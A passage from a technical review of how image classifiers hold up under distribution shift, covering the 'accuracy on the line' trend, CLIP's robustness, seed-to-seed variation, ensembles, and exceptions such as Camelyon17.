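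Part of this evening-out would happen in any network that became more accurate. Suppose a network gets 60% right in the centre and 43% near the edge, a ratio of 0.72. If it improves to 90% and 82%, the ratio rises to 0.91, even though the gap between centre and edge is the same in logits. SI-Score therefore shows where the larger, better-trained networks gain accuracy, but not that they gain more there than their overall accuracy would predict. The position test also confounds position with cropping, because objects near the edge are partly outside the picture.

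### Whether scale helps disproportionately

D'Amour and colleagues give mean accuracies for two types of model at opposite ends of the range: a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and BiT (Big Transfer), a ResNet-101x3 trained first on 300 million JFT images and then on ImageNet. The last four rows are ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, and the three columns on the right are calculated from the accuracies.

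| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% | 10.3 | 43% | 0.68 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% | 26.1 | 35% | 1.13 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% | 11.6 | 30% | 0.52 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 55.5% | 35.8 | 45% | 1.63 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% | 37.1 | 41% | 2.15 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% | 41.5 | 46% | 2.26 |

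Whether BiT gains disproportionately on ObjectNet depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Its gain on ObjectNet is two and a half times its gain on ImageNet in percentage points and about 1.65 times in logits, but it removes a smaller share of the errors on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. On brightness, BiT gains slightly more than on ImageNet in percentage points but less in logits.

Effective robustness is accuracy beyond what the linear trend predicts, so a larger gain under shift doesn't establish it, even on the logit scale. BiT would lie exactly on the ObjectNet trend if the slope were 1.65, and above it if the trend were flatter. The trend has to be fitted to many standard models rather than just these two, since a straight line passes through any two points.

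The two descriptions of the evidence need not conflict. If the trend relating them is steep, accuracy under shift can rise by more points than ImageNet accuracy and still be predictable from it. "Disproportionately" fairly describes the gains in points, but those gains don't establish that scale makes a model more robust than its ImageNet accuracy implies.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes, but the ObjectNet figures cover only 113. Those 113 are probably harder than average, because networks that differ only in their random seed disagree more often on them, even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A fairer comparison would use ImageNet accuracy on the same 113 classes. Image resolution may matter too. Djolonga and colleagues found that testing at a better-chosen resolution, and briefly fine-tuning the network for it, could substantially raise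 accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. BiT is also larger than the ResNet-50 and was trained on far more data, so the table can't show which difference matters.

### Model size and training data as separate causes

The full results of Taori and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because they include families of models trained on the same data but differing in size. Four ResNeXt-101 networks of increasing width were all pretrained on the same billion Instagram photographs. Their ImageNet accuracy rises from 82.7% to 85.4%, while their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stays between 1.3 and 1.6 points. The accuracy of five BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K rises from 80.4% to 85.2%, while their effective robustness stays slightly negative, between −1.4 and −0.3 points.

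In both families, larger networks are more accurate but no further above the trend. But an Instagram network and a BiT network that both score about 84.2% on ImageNet differ by 2.3 points in effective robustness. Their architectures aren't identical, but size and architecture rarely move a model off the trend, so the training data are the more likely cause.

Extra training data can matter far more on other distribution shifts than on ImageNetV2, which is a mild one. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the best model trained with extra data has an effective robustness of 29.1 points.

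### Why CLIP models lie above the ImageNet line

The clearest departures from the trend came with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million images and their accompanying text, so that an image and its own caption get similar representations and mismatched pairs don't. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet examples.

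Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts. Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the best CLIP model's features, using ImageNet's training labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. A large gain in ordinary accuracy can bring no gain under shift if it comes from fitting the model more closely to one dataset.

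CLIP differs from a standard classifier in so many ways that its advantage could have several causes. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested them one at a time:

- **Captions.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. A CLIP model that learned from these captions followed roughly the same trend as a classifier that learned from the class labels of the same images. Starting from the text network of the original CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.
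- **The training objective.** Other methods that learn by comparing pairs of images, as CLIP compares images with texts, gave little or no effective robustness when they used ImageNet's images.
- **The class descriptions.** Over a hundred variations in the wording raised effective robustness only when they lowered accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect.
- **The images.** They trained a network on the images alone from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions, and had similar effective robustness.

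The amount of training data is an unlikely explanation, because training on random subsets of ImageNet hadn't changed effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the kinds of images in the training set. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this with a wider range of networks. CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while those trained on captioned ImageNet images were not.

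The best source of training images depends on the test set. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on images from six web sources. All six gave the same trend on ImageNetV2, but images from Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. A half-and-half mixture of YFCC and LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web, produced a trend between those of the two sources, even when the mixture was twice as large as either.

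Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the logits of two CLIP models, each trained on one of the two sources. The ensemble followed the same trend as a single model trained on the mixture. An ensemble can therefore depart from its members' trends when they learned from different data, but here it fell between those trends rather than above both. A deep ensemble whose members all learned from ImageNet lacks this variety of training data.

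Shi and colleagues dispute whether CLIP's advantage should count as robustness. When they replaced ImageNet with a test set made from YFCC, the ImageNet models appeared more robust than CLIP. When they used two ordinary test sets as predictors instead of one, the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION images fell from 6.0 points to zero. For larger published LAION models, it fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

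This suggests that CLIP does well on unusual images because it is good at the broader range of images it learned from, which is consistent with the finding that training data are the cause. The extra accuracy is just as real for someone who needs to classify sketches. The method also requires knowing the training data, so it can't be applied directly to the original CLIP, whose data are private.

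*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered CLIP's training images but kept the natural photographs. The filtering changed effective robustness on ImageNet-R and sketches, but hardly changed it on shifts made of natural photographs, so some of CLIP's success on renditions probably comes from having seen renditions in training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly qualifies these findings. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training sets, and finds that selecting images carefully matters more than having more of them. Under two kinds of attack, a model trained on 400 million selected images did better than one trained on a much larger version of the same collection. The comparison uses the success rates of attacks and corruptions, not effective robustness.

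Some differences in robustness that look like effects of training data come from how images are preprocessed. CLIP's vision transformers are less robust to Gaussian noise than transformers trained on labelled images, and *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traces this to the constants that rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Swapping CLIP's constants for another common set made the models more robust to noise. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), large pre-trained models performed well on datasets with controlled shifts but were often less effective on real-world ones.

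*CLIMP* (2026) challenges the importance of data most directly. It builds a CLIP-type model from Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Trained on 12 million images, the model averages 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, two points more than the best transformer trained for comparison. On one variant, ImageNet-O, it also beats a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. The paper concludes that architecture can matter more than the amount of data.

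That conclusion goes further than the results support. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its designers meant it to test whether a model can detect unfamiliar objects. The Mamba models also lead by about three points on ImageNetV2, where accuracy follows ordinary ImageNet accuracy almost exactly, so they are probably better on ImageNet too. The transformer is still ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

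## Averaging fifty identically trained networks (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020)

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty ResNet-50 networks on the same ImageNet images with the same code, changing only the random seed. A ResNet-50 and a CLIP model can be expected to react differently to blur or odd camera angles because they differ in architecture, training data and training method. These fifty networks had none of those differences. They were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied widely on some stress tests. In an appendix, D'Amour and colleagues also averaged the networks' predictions.

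### Underspecification

The fifty networks were mainly meant to demonstrate underspecification. A pipeline (the full procedure for training and checking a model) is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

Suppose a network can recognise teapots either by their outline or by the fine texture of the glaze. Both features work on sharp photographs, so a network can rely on either and get the same in-distribution accuracy. Pixelation removes the texture but leaves the outline. If the random seed affects which feature a network relies on, it also affects how well the network recognises pixelated teapots, and this difference doesn't show up in accuracy on the ordinary test set.

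D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. If every teapot in the training set stood on a kitchen table, a network that used the table as a clue would score higher on the ordinary test, and probably every run would learn to do so. An underspecified pipeline doesn't have this mismatch, and whether a given run produces a good or a bad model is a matter of chance.

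One can detect underspecification by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report that changing the random seed had substantial effects in every field where they tried it. For example, the seed affected how well a model detected eye disease in images from a type of camera absent from its training data.

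D'Amour and colleagues published the journal version in 2022. In its abstract, they word the definition more carefully, explaining what a pipeline is and requiring the equally good models to be "distinct", but their main claim is the same as in 2020.

### The spread between seeds

The four corruptions in this table come from ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between the fifty networks. The last column gives a calculated upper limit on how much of that variation comes from random sampling of a finite test set.

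| Test set | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Most that test-set luck could cause, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Accuracy varied most on pixelated images, where the standard deviation was 24 times as large as on ImageNet. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the worst of the fifty networks should get about 14% of the pixelated images right and the best about 25%. D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some corruptions varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test. That fits pixelation, but the spread on brightness is only about three times the ImageNet figure and the spread on ObjectNet about twice. They found a similar pattern in BiT, the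 larger network pretrained on 300 million images, when they varied only the seed for fine-tuning.

Accuracy also varied more under shift in other experiments, though not in all of them. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), a hundred ResNet-14 networks that differed only in their seed varied significantly in accuracy on the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports results on PACS, a dataset of the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. Across three seeds, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.19 points in distribution and 1.32 points on a new style. But for a ResNet-152, the standard deviation was slightly smaller under shift (0.52 points, against 0.64 in distribution). Three runs are too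 few to estimate a standard deviation well, so both comparisons are weak evidence.

Networks with similar average accuracy can still differ on many individual images. On average, two of the fifty networks give different labels to 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Their accuracies on ObjectNet hardly differ, because each network correctly labels about as many images that the other gets wrong. Some of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet probably comes from its harder classes.

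### How much of the spread is luck

A network can score above average because it is better, or because the test set happens to contain images that suit it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a way to separate the two. For image *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the share of training runs that classify it correctly. For a test set of *n* images, the variance in accuracy between runs is on average

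$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{acc}_S) \approx \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first term is the variance in true accuracy, meaning the accuracy each network would have on an unlimited supply of similar images. The second term is the variance due to chance, which shrinks as the test set grows.

Jordan trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. With long training, their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.033 points. Errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

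The same reasoning gives the last column of the table. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed its value at the mean accuracy. For pixelation, that value is 0.197 × 0.803, or about 0.16. Dividing by the 50,000 images and taking the square root gives 0.18 points. The observed spread is 2.4 points, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between the networks. Most of the spread on contrast and motion blur does too.

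On ImageNet, the disagreement rate gives a tighter limit. If a run gets an image right with probability *p*, two runs differ in whether they get it right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). They can differ in this way only on images they label differently, which are 16% of the total. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is therefore at most 8%, so luck can cause a spread of at most 0.13 points. The observed spread is about 0.1 points, and luck could account for nearly all of it. Luck could also account for the spread on ObjectNet, if the 113 shared classes have about 18,000 images. The fifty networks make different mistakes on ObjectNet, but their accuracies there aren't good evidence that some are better than others.

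Jordan also measured true accuracy for 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. True differences between networks are therefore larger on some natural shifts, but all three figures are far below the 2.4 points on pixelation.

Small test-set differences between seeds can look important. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found differences of about half a point, which he notes is sometimes enough to get a paper published. If the standard deviation is 0.11 points, one would expect roughly that gap between the best and worst of 50 networks. By Jordan's analysis, most of such a gap would probably disappear on new photographs.

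### Accuracy as the ensemble grows

D'Amour and colleagues built ensembles of increasing size from the fifty networks and compared their ImageNet accuracy with their accuracy on the stress tests. Adding members raised ImageNet accuracy, and stress-test accuracy rose with it. They describe this as "a well-known phenomenon in the image robustness literature" and cite the surveys by Taori and colleagues and by Djolonga and colleagues.

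The two surveys support a slightly different claim, that ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift are correlated across single networks. Neither included a test of averaging networks. Their results predict the effect of ensembling only if an ensemble behaves like a single network with the same ordinary accuracy, and that assumption is in dispute.

The averaging experiment is direct evidence that ensembling improves accuracy under shift, at least for ResNet-50s on these stress tests. It can't show whether the improvement is larger than the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts, because none of the fifty networks is as accurate on ImageNet as the ensemble. The best one is probably only about 0.2 points above their mean accuracy.

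The disagreement rates help explain why averaging can improve both accuracies. When two networks predict the same class, their average does too, so a two-network ensemble can correct one network's mistake only on images where the two disagree. They disagree on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

The disagreement rates also give a minimum for how many mistakes two networks share. On ObjectNet, two networks agree on about 49% of the images, but each is right on only 26%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Averaging the two can't correct these mistakes. On ImageNet, the minimum is 8%.

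An experiment by Jordan on CIFAR-10 shows that two sets of equally accurate networks can gain different amounts from averaging, at least in-distribution. He weakened the training in two ways, either removing 80% of the images or leaving out random changes to them, such as flips and shifts. Single networks averaged about 87.5% accuracy in both cases. A large ensemble reached 89.8% with the smaller training set and 91.2% without the random changes. The networks trained without random changes also had 3.5 times as much variance in accuracy between runs.

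### The best member against the ensemble

D'Amour and colleagues also compared the ensembles with the best single network on each test set. The ensemble had to be larger to beat the best network on the stress tests than on ImageNet. On pixelation, even the average of all fifty networks did not beat the best one. They conclude that when a pipeline is underspecified, choosing one model with the desired behaviour may work better than averaging all the models it returns.

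At first sight, this seems to conflict with the finding that averaging helps on stress tests. But the best member is a harder target on some tests than on others, simply because the members are more spread out. The largest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. An ensemble must gain at least that much over a typical member to match the best one:

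| Test set | Standard deviation | Expected lead of the best of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 5.4 points |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 1.8 points |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 1.6 points |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.2 | 0.5 points |

An ensemble that gained exactly two points on every test set would beat the expected best member on five of them and lose clearly on pixelation, even though averaging helped equally everywhere. The failure on pixelation therefore shows that the gain from averaging was smaller than the best network's lead (probably around five points), not that averaging works badly there.

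Most of the best network's 0.2-point lead on ImageNet probably comes from luck and would vanish on new photographs, so nearly any gain from averaging would be enough to beat it there. On new pixelated images, the best network would keep almost all of its lead.

Small ensembles face an unfair comparison, since someone who trains five networks can average five but can't pick the best of fifty. With equal numbers, the target is lower:

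| Networks trained | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead on ImageNet | Lead on pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.22 points | 5.4 points |

This objection doesn't apply to the full ensemble of fifty, which was less accurate on pixelated images than its best member, and both approaches require training all fifty networks. Selection also needs less computation to classify images, because only one network runs on each image instead of fifty.

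### Whether one can find the best member

The comparison uses labels from the stress test to identify the best network. A hospital about to buy a new type of camera, or a company whose users will upload photographs of unknown quality, may have no labelled images from the new source. It then has to choose a network by its ordinary accuracy, average the networks, or pick one at random.

Choosing by ordinary accuracy is hardly better than choosing at random. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves and picked the quarter of networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. Since ordinary accuracy didn't predict which networks would do better on more images of the same kind, there is little reason to expect it to predict which ones will handle pixelation well. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*,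 make the general point that selecting models for use under shift by their in-distribution performance requires further assumptions.

Without labels from the new source, the realistic alternative to an ensemble is a typical member, and averaging beats a typical member on the stress tests. Choosing a network at random is also risky because about one in twenty would score four or more points below the mean on pixelation.

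Selecting a single network becomes much more attractive with even a small number of labels. If someone labels 1,000 pixelated images and picks whichever of the fifty networks does best on them, the luck in the measured accuracies has a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, compared with about 2.4 for the true differences. Assuming normal distributions, the chosen network would on average be at least 4.8 points better than a typical one. With only 100 images, the expected advantage is still at least 2.8 points. On ObjectNet, the same labeling would gain almost nothing, because the networks differ so little in true accuracy.

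Anyone can make labeled test images for a known corruption such as pixelation by applying it to the ordinary test images and keeping their labels. But someone who knows that pixelated images are coming can also train on distorted images, which may help far more than picking a seed that happens to do well on them. In the survey by Taori and colleagues, DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mean accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points. D'Amour and Heller suggest data augmentation, pretraining and building in causal structure as ways to improve performance once suitable stress tests are in place.

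Choosing the network that does best on one stress test may also fail to help on another. D'Amour and Heller highlight one of the fifty networks in their plot to illustrate that its performance on one corruption may be a poor guide to its performance on others. If the results on two corruptions were unrelated, the best network on pixelation would be average on contrast. Averaging the networks doesn't require the user to guess which corruption will matter.

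In some tasks, though, the same seeds do well on every shift. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP networks to judge whether two objects in an image are the same. In the two best-performing setups, most of the five seeds did well on all three shifted test sets, while one or two did much worse on all three. The networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training images. Here a small labelled sample from any one of the shifted sets would probably be enough to identify the seeds that do badly on all three.

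Selection therefore makes most sense when the networks truly differ under shift, the user has labelled examples of that shift, and running many networks takes a lot of computation. A user can also select the best networks and then average them. The ten best of fifty networks on pixelation would have a mean individual accuracy about 3.3 points above that of all fifty, before any gain from averaging them.

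### Why ordinary accuracy predicts so little across seeds

ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy under shift well across architectures, but barely does across the fifty seeds. These results can both be true of the same linear trend, because the fifty networks cover only a tiny part of it. A correlation weakens when the data cover only a narrow range of the predictor, which statisticians call restriction of range.

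To see how strong the effect is, write a network's shifted accuracy as a linear function of its ordinary accuracy plus an unrelated deviation. If the slope is *w*, the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy is σₓ and that of the deviations is σₑ, the share of variation that ordinary accuracy explains is

$$r^2 = \frac{w^2\sigma_x^2}{w^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Take an invented trend on which each extra point on ImageNet comes with two extra points on pixelation, and let the deviations have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The slope and the deviations are the same in both rows of this table:

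| Networks compared | Spread in ImageNet accuracy (σₓ) | Spread in pixelation accuracy due to the trend | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architectures | 5 points | 10 points | 95% |
| Different seeds | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.7% |

Deviations from the trend are small compared with its effect across different architectures, but they account for nearly all the variation across seeds. The trend's real share of that variation is probably even lower than 0.7%, because the 0.1-point spread in measured ImageNet accuracy is mostly luck. If true accuracy varies by only 0.03 points, as in Jordan's ImageNet experiment, the trend explains less than 0.1% of the variation on pixelation.

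Changing other parts of the training makes the trend visible again, even within one type of model. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, the optimisation method, the length of training and the number of training images on CIFAR-10. They tested the models on CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected version of the test set. These choices change ordinary accuracy much more than the seed does, and the models lay close to one line (R² = 0.99). The mild shift also helps, because it probably leaves less room for deviations than pixelation does.

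Restriction of range explains why the correlation is so weak, but not why networks with the same ordinary accuracy differ so much on pixelated images. The general account, called underspecification, is that the training data leave several solutions equally good, but this doesn't identify the features that separate a network with 14% accuracy from one with 25%. Jordan likewise found that true accuracy varies more between runs when the test data differ from the training data, and says the reason is unknown.

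The spread between seeds also affects how one should measure effective robustness. Two of the fifty networks could have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by ten points on pixelation, so one would appear far more robust even though both had the same architecture, data and training method. If an ensemble were compared with only one network, and that network came from a bad seed, the ensemble would look much better than it should. Comparing the ensemble with the mean of several single networks largely removes this problem.

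## The linear trend beyond ImageNet and its exceptions (Miller and colleagues, 2021)

Miller and colleagues tested whether other image tasks, and models that aren't neural networks, show linear trends like the one on ImageNet. On most of the shifts they tried, the models lay close to a line, but on a few there was hardly any trend.

### The models and the fits

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and evaluated them about 100,000 times. They ran each model on several test sets and often tested the intermediate versions saved during training as well. The simplest models include nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the training images most similar to it. Others are logistic regression, random forests, convolutional networks and transformers. For each pair of test sets, they plotted the models on probit axes and fitted a line:

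| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet images only) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
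| Wildlife photos, from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife tasks come from practical applications. In the satellite task, a model sorts images into 62 types of land or building use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted images from 2016 to 2018. The shifted score is the model's lowest accuracy across five world regions, usually in Africa.

The wildlife photos come from automatic cameras, 243 for training and 48 others for the shifted test. A model has to name the species in each photo, if there is one. The score is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Many species have ten or fewer test images, so the scores are noisy, which probably explains part of the looser fit. In one set of runs, the error bars of every model except AlexNet reached the line.

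Even with an R² of 0.995, the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation about 7% as large as that of their shifted accuracies. If the standard deviation of the shifted accuracies were 0.7 on the probit scale, the scatter would be about 0.05, or one percentage point for a model with 88% accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 also has only about 2,000 images, so chance alone gives such a model's measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.7 points. An ensemble that beat the line by half a point would be hard to distinguish from single models that happened to fall slightly above it.

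### Changes that move a model along the line

Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line. This held on CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10, foggy images and the satellite task. The CIFAR-10 experiments covered three types of model, from a linear classifier on raw pixels to a ResNet, and training sets as small as 1,000 images.

Averaging the predictions of several networks also improves accuracy. But the linear trend seen with longer training runs and larger training sets doesn't necessarily extend to ensembles, because those changes still produce a single model.

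The collection does include one kind of ensemble, though, the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests. In the satellite task, Miller and colleagues varied the depth of the trees and their number, from 10 to 200. Together, the forests and the other models in that experiment followed the line for average accuracy with an R² above 0.99. This is weak evidence about deep ensembles, because the pooled fit doesn't isolate the effect of adding trees and because forests that work on raw pixels are far less accurate than modern networks.

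The wildlife task is an exception to the rule about training settings. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, those trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tended to have higher effective robustness, lying above the line for those trained without it. However, the most accurate networks on both tests used no weight decay.

Different training data could also move models off the line. When Miller and colleagues used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10, the networks were above the CIFAR-10 line. But after further training on CIFAR-10, pretrained networks were on the same line as networks trained from scratch. In the wildlife task, pretrained networks stayed on a different line from networks trained from scratch.

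### How far the line might extend

Miller and colleagues turn the pattern into a conjecture. For a shift such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, there is a slope *u* and an offset *v* such that

$$\left|\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\Phi\!\left(u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))+v\right)\right|\le 0.01$$

for every model *f* that someone has trained in the standard way, by minimising the average error on the training set alone. In other words, the effective robustness of such a model is at most one point in either direction. It isn't clear whether this covers deep ensembles. Each member is trained in the standard way, but nobody trains the average itself. Miller and colleagues leave open which models the conjecture applies to.

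Miller and colleagues also show that some combinations of models must leave the line. Suppose a ten-class task has a hypothetical line with *u* = 1 and *v* = −0.5. A network with 95% ordinary accuracy then gets 87.4% under shift. If random guesses replace its answers on a randomly chosen half of the images, its ordinary accuracy falls to 52.5% and its accuracy under shift falls to 48.7%. The line predicts only 33.1% under shift for a model with 52.5% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness is +15.6 points. Relative robustness is −38.7 points because the guessing makes the network much less accurate under shift. Miller and colleagues knew of no useful model trained only on the original data that was far from these lines.

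### What domain adaptation theory allows

Theory gave little reason to expect such regular results. Domain adaptation is the study of how to apply a model trained on one distribution to another, and its guarantees typically have the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_1(f)-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)|\le d,$$

where *d* is a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If *d* is 0.2, a classifier with 75% ordinary accuracy can have anything from 55% to 95% under shift, and two classifiers that are equally good on the ordinary test can differ by 40 points.

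A bound like this gives a precise prediction only when *d* is small, and it then predicts that the two accuracies are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found that shifted accuracy was often highly predictable but well below ordinary accuracy. This doesn't contradict the bounds, which are loose because they must hold for a very broad range of classifiers, including ones nobody would train. On some shifts, however, ordinary models do differ by tens of points.

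### Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10

Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, gave one of the weakest linear trends on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44.

The strength of the linear trend depended on the structure of the noise. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar, so their values rise and fall together from one image to the next. When Miller and colleagues generated noise that varies in the same way, with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. They tried this because a simple mathematical model of the trend suggested that a line should appear when a shift only rescales the covariance.

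Eight other corruptions of CIFAR-10, including snow, frost and defocus blur, had linear trends with an R² of about 0.94 or more, while several others had no linear trend. Many corruptions had more linear trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

With an R² of 0.44, many single models lie well above the line, so an ensemble above it would not stand out.

### Tumour images from a new hospital

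The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. The task is to predict whether the centre of a small tissue patch contains any tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals, and the shifted test patches come from another hospital, which stains and scans its slides differently. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

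Models that scored about 95% on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is useless, to 95% at the new hospital. Their ordinary test scores therefore couldn't be used to predict which ones would fail there.

One possible explanation is luck in training, since networks that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently under shift. Miller and colleagues therefore trained each model ten times and plotted its average accuracies. These are the fits with and without averaging:

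| Training | R², single runs | R², accuracies averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

With standard training, averaging accuracies across random seeds made no difference to the fit, so the seed can't be the main reason for the spread. Random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining, raised accuracy at the new hospital and made it much more predictable. But all the models trained this way had fairly high ordinary accuracy, so it is unclear whether the tight trend would extend to weaker ones. Stopping each standard run when it did best on ordinary validation images also raised R², to 0.77 for the averaged accuracies, though Miller and colleagues don't explain why.

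Miller and colleagues averaged the accuracies of the ten runs, not their predictions. Their result shows that the differences between models persist when luck in training averages out, but it doesn't show how accurate an ensemble of the ten runs would be. An ensemble can be more or less accurate than its members are on average. Suppose three networks each classify two thirds of the patches correctly, and each is wrong on a different third. Their average accuracy is 67%, but a majority vote is right on every patch because two of the networks always are. If each network is instead right on a different third, their average accuracy is 33% and the majority vote is always wrong.

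The test set may add to the spread. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide look alike, so a network that handles one slide's colours poorly can misclassify thousands of them.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10's airplanes and cats. They built test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. As the number of originals grew, the R² of the linear trend rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the trend much less, and R² was still 0.89 with only two originals per class.

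Similar images in the training and test sets can also distort scores on the ordinary test. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset had photographs from the same burst in both the training set and the ordinary test set. On that version, pretrained networks all scored high on the ordinary test, but their scores on photographs from new cameras differed widely.

### Later surveys

Larger surveys suggest that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are favourable cases. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned more than 31,000 versions of them on other datasets. They compared ordinary and shifted accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets and saw four patterns:

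- On some pairs, the two accuracies rose together along a clear line.
- On others, models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, as on Camelyon17.
- Sometimes every model did very badly under shift, whatever its ordinary accuracy.
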